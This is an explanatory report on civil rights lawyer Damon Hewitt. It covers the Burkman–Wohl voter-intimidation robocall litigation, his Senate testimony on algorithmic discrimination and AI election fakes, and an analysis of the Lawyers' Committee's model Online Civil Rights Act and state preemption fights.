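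Voters reported the calls to the Election Protection hotline. On October 16, 2020, the Lawyers' Committee and the law firm Orrick, Herrington & Sutcliffe sued on behalf of the National Coalition and eight voters. Clarke still led the Lawyers' Committee, and Hewitt was her executive vice president. Judge Victor Marrero issued a restraining order on October 28, describing the men's actions as "electoral terror". He barred them from sending more mass messages before the election without permission and ordered them to send a corrective call to everyone on the list.

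The order came nine weeks after the calls and six days before the election. The men had until the next afternoon to prove they had complied, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Enjoining False Robocalls About Voting by Mail* (2023). Instead, their lawyer wrote that the criminal charges they faced made this difficult. On October 30, Marrero found that he still lacked enough information to tell whether they had obeyed, so it is uncertain how many people heard the correction before they voted.

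In March 2023, Marrero ruled for the plaintiffs on every claim without a trial. One claim was under Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act, which bans intimidating, threatening or coercing voters, or attempting to do so. Another was under the Ku Klux Klan Act of 1871, which lets people sue over conspiracies to use force or intimidation to stop citizens from voting. Nobody had threatened violence, so the case depended partly on whether a threat of debt collection or arrest was enough. The federal government filed a statement supporting the plaintiffs on that point, according to the Lawyers' Committee's *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation vs. Wohl*. Since the Voting Rights Act covers attempts, the plaintiffs did not have to show how many people the calls had kept from voting.

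The parties settled in April 2024, a week before a jury was due to decide how much Burkman and Wohl should pay. *Enjoining False Robocalls About Voting by Mail* (Reagan, 2023) records in a later update that the two men agreed to pay $393,000 over time. That is about $4.60 a call. They also conceded a $1 million judgment, which would rise to $1.25 million if they missed an early deadline and did not make up the payment, according to Our Time Press' *AG James Secures Relief from Conspiracy Theorists*. It is unclear how much they have paid.

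The company that sent the calls paid New York $50,000 and agreed to screen election-related calls. Acting on a tip from the Lawyers' Committee, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed a $5.1 million fine against Burkman and Wohl in 2021 and issued a penalty order in 2023. In Ohio, both men pleaded guilty to telecommunications fraud. The court sentenced them to two years' probation, six months of electronic monitoring and 500 hours of helping to register voters, according to The Hill's *Judge says Jacob Wohl, Jack Burkman violated Voting Rights Act, KKK Act*. In Michigan, they pleaded no contest and received a year's probation in December 2025, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Burkman and Wohl Sentenced for Intimidating Voters in Robocall Case* (2025).

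Hewitt said the settlement should send "an emphatic message" to anyone who tries to stop Black people from voting. The money may well deter people like Burkman and Wohl, but a lawsuit is much less of a threat to someone who hides their identity or lives abroad. Burkman and Wohl were unusually easy to catch. They named themselves in the recording, the calls displayed Burkman's phone number, and both men admitted responsibility in court.

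### How Hewitt presented AI to Congress

By 2023, Hewitt was presenting AI as a new form of an old civil rights problem. He made this argument that September at a congressional briefing with Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, a few weeks after the 60th anniversary of the March on Washington. In a statement from the Lawyers' Committee, he said the 1963 marchers' demand for "jobs and freedom" still stood, but algorithms that entrench discrimination now threatened both.

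Hewitt said developers build AI systems with data that reflects "generations of redlining, segregation and such", according to The Hill's *Booker, experts highlight civil rights concerns in artificial intelligence*. (Redlining is the denial of loans and insurance to Black neighbourhoods.) He said algorithms help decide matters such as bail, rental housing and school places. His clients made a very similar argument about Road Home, where the formula carried an old inequality in home values into a new programme.

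Officials could produce the same kind of harm with arithmetic, so Hewitt's description of the threat as "unprecedented" is only partly accurate. But software can apply a flawed rule to far more people, who may have more trouble finding out what the rule is.

On November 8, 2023, Hewitt discussed elections at the fifth of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings between senators and leaders from business and civil society. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, convened the forum with Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. In *Written Statement of Damon T. Hewitt*, Hewitt (2023) based his argument on the robocall case. Burkman and Wohl had not used AI, and he acknowledged that their methods looked "primitive by 2023 standards". He drew three lessons from the case about what AI might add.

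The first was that targeting voters by race is cheap. Burkman and Wohl had used zip codes as a rough guide to race, but Hewitt said others could buy lists of individual Black voters for as little as 8 cents a person and refine them with predictive software. He took that price from a 2013 *Forbes* article about a data broker, so it was already ten years old. At that price, a list of 85,307 people would cost about $6,800, nearly seven times what Burkman paid for the calls, although better targeting might have wasted fewer of them.

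Hewitt's second lesson was that deceptive messages are cheap to produce and that AI would make them cheaper. AI could write and record them in many languages almost instantly, imitate the voice of an election official or a relative, and follow up with emails and fake social media accounts. The robocall case only weakly supports his point about cost, because AI could have saved Burkman and Wohl only the few hundred dollars they paid the actress. It better supports his point about persuasion, because they had to use one script and one unfamiliar voice for everybody, a constraint that AI removes.

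The last lesson concerned trust, as Burkman and Wohl had posed as a civil rights organisation to borrow the credibility of real ones. Hewitt feared that a flood of convincing fakes would lead people to dismiss true information as fake, and that the communities under attack would eventually disengage from democracy altogether. This would be a particular problem for the Lawyers' Committee, whose hotline is useful only if voters believe its volunteers.

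At least one of Hewitt's forecasts about 2024 proved close to accurate. He had warned of cloned calls from "trusted public figures," and less than three months later, in January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a robocall shortly before the state's presidential primary. In it, an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. The FCC later fined the political consultant behind the call $6 million. Biden still won the primary as a write-in candidate, and one incident is little evidence of how common such deception became.

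His larger predictions are harder to test. He described an "October surprise" in which fake recordings of every candidate using racial slurs appear days before an election, but he presented this as a hypothetical and did not say how likely it was. Even a full count of AI fakes would not show whether the fakes affected how people voted or whether they voted.

There is some reason to doubt they would have a large effect. Hewitt told the forum that AI could give almost anyone with a laptop the kind of online influence the Kremlin had. But in his later answers to Tillis, he cited a 2023 study of Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign by Gregory Eady and colleagues. They concluded that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked. The study covered only one campaign on one platform, and it did not test a last-minute lie about when or where to vote, which could do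 harm without changing anyone's opinions.

Hewitt based his best argument for new legislation on that kind of lie. He asked what anyone could do about a fake election-day message saying that a polling place had lost power and that voting had moved to the next day. The robocall case suggests that the courts could do very little. Even though the defendants in that case had given their own names, a restraining order took nine weeks and a settlement took more than three years. Hewitt therefore wanted the law to require developers to prevent such harm, and he closed his statement with five principles for that law.

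## What has Hewitt asked lawmakers to do about AI, and what has come of it?

In December 2023, a month after the AI Insight Forum, the Lawyers' Committee published the Online Civil Rights Act, a 30-page model bill for regulating AI nationwide. Hewitt had given senators five principles at the forum, and in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on December 13 he listed six: a ban on algorithmic discrimination, assessments before and after release, a duty of care, transparency, data protection and strong enforcement. The bill turns these into specific duties for businesses that build or use algorithms. Congress has not enacted it, and by September 2026 Hewitt was writing in defence of state law.

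### The Online Civil Rights Act, applied to tenant screening

Many landlords use software to score rental applicants. Hewitt (2023), in *Statement of Damon T. Hewitt*, told the Senate that these programs often produce flawed reports, and that the resulting rejections affect Black and Latino tenants most.

Suppose a company builds such a program from credit histories and eviction cases, and a landlord uses it to reject anyone with a low score. Under the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Online Civil Rights Act* (2023), the company is a "developer" and the landlord a "deployer". Both have duties because rental housing is on the bill's list of important matters, along with jobs, credit, insurance, health care, policing and elections. The landlord would still have duties if they made the final decision in person, because the bill also covers software that only helps someone decide.

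The bill bans disparate impact as well as deliberate discrimination. If the program rejected 40 per cent of Black applicants and 25 per cent of white ones, the businesses would therefore have to show that the scoring is necessary for a legitimate purpose, such as collecting rent. Rejected applicants could still win by proving that another method would serve that purpose with a smaller gap, such as one that ignores eviction cases the tenant won. This is easier for defendants than the test in the Road Home case, where the defendant had to prove that no better alternative existed.

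The applicants could challenge the program as a whole, without working out which input caused the gap, unless the defendant proved that the program's parts were separable. Judging a formula as a whole hurt Hewitt's clients in the Road Home appeal, because Judge Williams weighed the formula's helpful parts against its harmful ones, but here it would help tenants who cannot see how the software works.

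The bill's coverage has some odd limits. Its list of protected traits includes source of income, which could help tenants who pay with housing vouchers, but not age. Samantha Liapes, who was 48, could have used it to challenge Facebook's treatment of her based on her sex but not her age. The bill also applies only to AI and software of similar complexity, so it would probably not have covered the simple arithmetic behind Road Home. A survey-based score that Hewitt criticised in his testimony might also be too simple. In 2021, that score gave top priority for housing to 67 per cent of white and 46 per cent of Black homeless people under 25 in Los Angeles.

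Most of the day-to-day work would consist of audits and notices.

| Stage | Screening company | Landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Hire an independent auditor to examine the program's design, data and likely disparities | Hire an independent auditor to examine the planned use |
| First contact with an applicant | Post a short notice online if it has no direct relationship with the applicant | Give the applicant a notice of no more than 500 words |
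| After a rejection | Help the landlord answer the applicant's requests | On request, explain the result, including at least the three most significant factors |
| Every year | Review landlords' assessments and decide whether the program needs changes | Hire an independent auditor to assess the past year's results |

A business could skip the full audit only if harm was implausible. The bill defines harm as any adverse effect that is more than trivial, which surely includes losing a home because of a bad score, so almost every tenant-screening program would need a full audit. Small landlords are not exempt. A landlord with six flats would have to pay an auditor before using the program and again each year, and might go back to judging applicants by instinct, which may be no fairer.

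The businesses would send the full audits to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and publish summaries with any trade secrets removed. Anyone who had helped build the program or had a financial stake in either business could not serve as an auditor. But businesses would still choose their own auditors, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

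The data rules would let the landlord collect only the data it needs to handle the application. The screening company would need people's express consent to train its program on their personal data, and people could correct or delete that data. But the bill does not count publicly available information as personal data. Eviction records often come from public court files, so these protections might not cover some of the records that matter most to a rejected tenant.

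An applicant who sued could win three times their losses or $15,000 per violation, whichever was greater, plus punitive damages and legal fees. They would first have to notify the FTC and their state's attorney general, who would have 60 days to decide whether to join the case. A clause requiring private arbitration would not block the suit. If 1,000 applicants sued together over one violation each, the award could reach $15 million without proof that anyone lost money. The same $15,000 would apply to a missing notice as to a discriminatory rejection, which seems hard to justify.

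State attorneys general could also sue for penalties of up to 4 per cent of a company's average annual revenue or $15,000 per violation, whichever was greater. Hewitt insisted on a private right of action as well, because Black people historically could not rely on government agencies to defend their rights. That argument is stronger now that the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division has lost most of its attorneys.

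### What Hewitt means by "safe" AI

Hewitt told the Senate that an algorithm is safe if it has undergone an assessment before release, its makers and users take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and its use is neither unfair nor deceptive. A screening program that shuts out Black tenants without good reason is therefore unsafe. He said an algorithm is effective if it works as expected, intended and advertised, so a screening program that confuses two people with the same name is ineffective.

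The bill itself is stricter. A business must consider withdrawing its algorithm and reasonably conclude that substantial harm is unlikely, that the benefits to the people affected probably outweigh the costs, that those people can reasonably avoid the algorithm, and that deception is unlikely. The avoidance requirement is a problem for tenant screening because, as Hewitt testified, people looking for housing "may have no choice but to submit" to automated decisions. Read literally, the bill could prohibit even an accurate, unbiased screening program unless the landlord offered a way to avoid it.

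This may be a drafting mistake. Under the FTC's test, as Hewitt described it, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. A business can defend itself by rebutting any one of those three points, but under the bill it would have to rebut all three. The bill also directs the FTC to write rules within two years on when people can ask for a human decision instead, and those rules might solve the problem.

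Hewitt's requests to lawmakers are not mainly about AI causing a catastrophe or escaping human control. He ended his testimony by contrasting "futuristic science fiction" with algorithms that already harm Black people every day. He quoted Vice President Kamala Harris, who had said that threats causing harm now also demand action and "also feel existential" to many people. He did not dismiss the larger dangers or say how likely he thought they were. The bill's ban on "abnormally dangerous" activities might cover some catastrophic uses of AI, but the bill has no specific rules on loss of control.

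### The Senate hearing and Tillis's questions

Senator Amy Klobuchar chaired the December hearing on algorithms, competition and consumer rights, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The New Invisible Hand* (2023). Hewitt argued that redlining was an early algorithm, because officials used racial geography in a formula for distributing housing subsidies. He also argued that shopping around does not solve discrimination, because consumers rarely know which companies discriminate and making them go elsewhere is "itself a form of segregation".

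Hewitt's evidence is stronger on unequal results than on their causes. In his main statement, he said mortgage algorithms were 80 per cent more likely to reject Black applicants than similar white ones. His appendix gives the same figure for rejections by lenders, who used formulas required by the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, so the software may not explain the whole gap.

Another study in the appendix found that online lenders using algorithms charged Black and Latino homebuyers interest rates 0.053 percentage points higher than comparable borrowers, or about $159 a year on a $300,000 loan. But lenders who dealt with customers face to face discriminated more, so regulation that slows the spread of lending software could leave some borrowers worse off. The bill would require auditors to describe the process an algorithm replaces, but its ban on disparate impact has no exception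 for biased software, even if it is fairer than the people it replaces.

Hewitt said that if existing laws and agency resources were sufficient, algorithmic discrimination would not be so common. That doesn't show whether the laws or the resources are lacking. According to his appendix, the Justice Department already considers tenant screening subject to the Fair Housing Act. In housing, at least, the bigger problem may be that tenants cannot tell when a program has discriminated against them. The bill's audits and explanations would help with that more than another ban would.

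After the hearing, Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, sent written questions. Hewitt's answers are undated but probably come from around February 2, 2024, when another witness, Alford (2024), replied in *The New Invisible Hand*.

Tillis asked how Congress could prepare for AI's effects on competition without stifling innovation. Hewitt recommended the model bill and said its assessments would foster innovation by building expertise and establishing good practice. This is plausible for a company that learns from an audit how to fix its product. But he did not address the cost to small companies, which would have fewer customers to spread it over. In a separate answer, he said that smaller companies' algorithms also did harm, which helps explain why the bill gives them so little relief.

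It is also uncertain how much audits achieve on their own. In July 2020 Facebook's own civil rights auditors warned of possible algorithmic bias in its advertising, but its parent company didn't agree to reduce disparities in ad delivery until it settled with the Justice Department in 2022. One case doesn't prove much, but here it took a legal threat to secure the remedy. That supports Hewitt's case for enforcement more than his claim about assessments.

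Tillis also asked what unintended consequences might follow if Congress regulated algorithms. Hewitt named none, and said that compliance burdens and other effects were "sound investments in a freer, fairer, and more innovative future marketplace". He estimated neither the burdens nor the benefits, so this was more a statement of priorities than an answer. A better answer would have admitted that some businesses might abandon useful software, and explained why preventing discrimination was worth that loss.

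He was more convincing when Tillis asked whether algorithms needed more transparency or more privacy. Hewitt said the two support each other, because people who know how a system uses their data can decide whether to share it. A company can also explain how it scores people without publishing anyone's credit history.

The harder conflict is between privacy and testing for bias. A landlord cannot easily measure racial disparities without knowing or guessing applicants' race. Hewitt had acknowledged in his testimony that fair AI requires a lot of sensitive data, including on race and sex, and that people will provide it only if they trust companies to protect it. The bill removes the legal obstacle by allowing businesses to process personal data for audits, but applicants may still be unwilling to provide it. If some groups refuse more often than others, the audit results may be misleading.

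### The Senate roadmap and the AI Civil Rights Act

In May 2024, the four senators who had convened the AI forums published their policy roadmap. In the Lawyers' Committee's press release, *Legislation Needed Now to Prevent Discrimination and Other Harms*, Hewitt said the roadmap "seems more like a treadmill" and called it "completely devoid" of substantive recommendations on the issues that civil rights groups had raised. That was an exaggeration, since the release acknowledged that the senators had called for a comprehensive privacy law and more money for election administration. But they had said nothing about AI in policing, criminal justice or immigration enforcement, all of which the model bill covers. Twenty other organisations had endorsed the bill by then.

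The AI Civil Rights Act is the closest Congress has come to Hewitt's proposal. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in September 2024, and he and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York reintroduced it on December 2, 2025. Like the model bill, it would ban algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, require independent audits before and after release, and let individuals sue. It does not appear to have passed either chamber. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

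The resemblance does not prove that Hewitt's organisation shaped the act. The Lawyers' Committee explains in its *Online Civil Rights Act Highlights and Summary of Key Provisions* that it adapted its bill from earlier proposals in Congress, California and the District of Columbia. These included Markey's own Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act and the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, whose ban on discrimination Hewitt had recommended to the Senate as a model. A House committee had approved the privacy bill 53–2 in 2022, so parts of his programme had support from both parties before he presented it.

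### The turn to state law

Much of the model bill depends on disparate impact, a legal theory that President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to abandon as far as the law allows. He argued that it pushes employers to discriminate, because they balance their results by race to avoid lawsuits. A cautious employer might well do that, but disparate impact law allows a gap in results that a business can justify, and the model bill keeps that defence.

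State laws offer another route, which the Lawyers' Committee had used before. Its *Digital Justice Initiative Legislation* page lists its work on District of Columbia legislation and a report on applying state public accommodations laws to online commerce. Those laws ban discrimination by businesses open to the public. The model bill has no clause displacing state law, so states could have gone further even if Congress had passed it. Some have continued to legislate, including Connecticut, which had enacted new laws on AI and consumer data by June 2026, according to Law360's *State Privacy & AI Watch*.

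In September 2026, the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, published Hewitt's essay "Why State Law is Critical to Holding Tech Companies Accountable and Protecting Civil Rights" in *Our Tech, Our Future*, a collection by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues. A month earlier, Brown (2026) reported in *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* that advocates feared new federal policies could make it harder for states to regulate discriminatory AI.

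Those fears were partly about preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Early versions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the main tax and spending law of 2025, included a moratorium on state and local AI regulation, according to the ACLU of Maine. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

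By June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House had drafted a narrower form of preemption. Their proposal would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, but would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The effect on Hewitt's agenda would depend on what counts as development. A state could probably still penalise a landlord for using a discriminatory screening program, but it might not be able to make the company that built the underlying model test it for bias before release, which is when Hewitt most wants companies to find bias.
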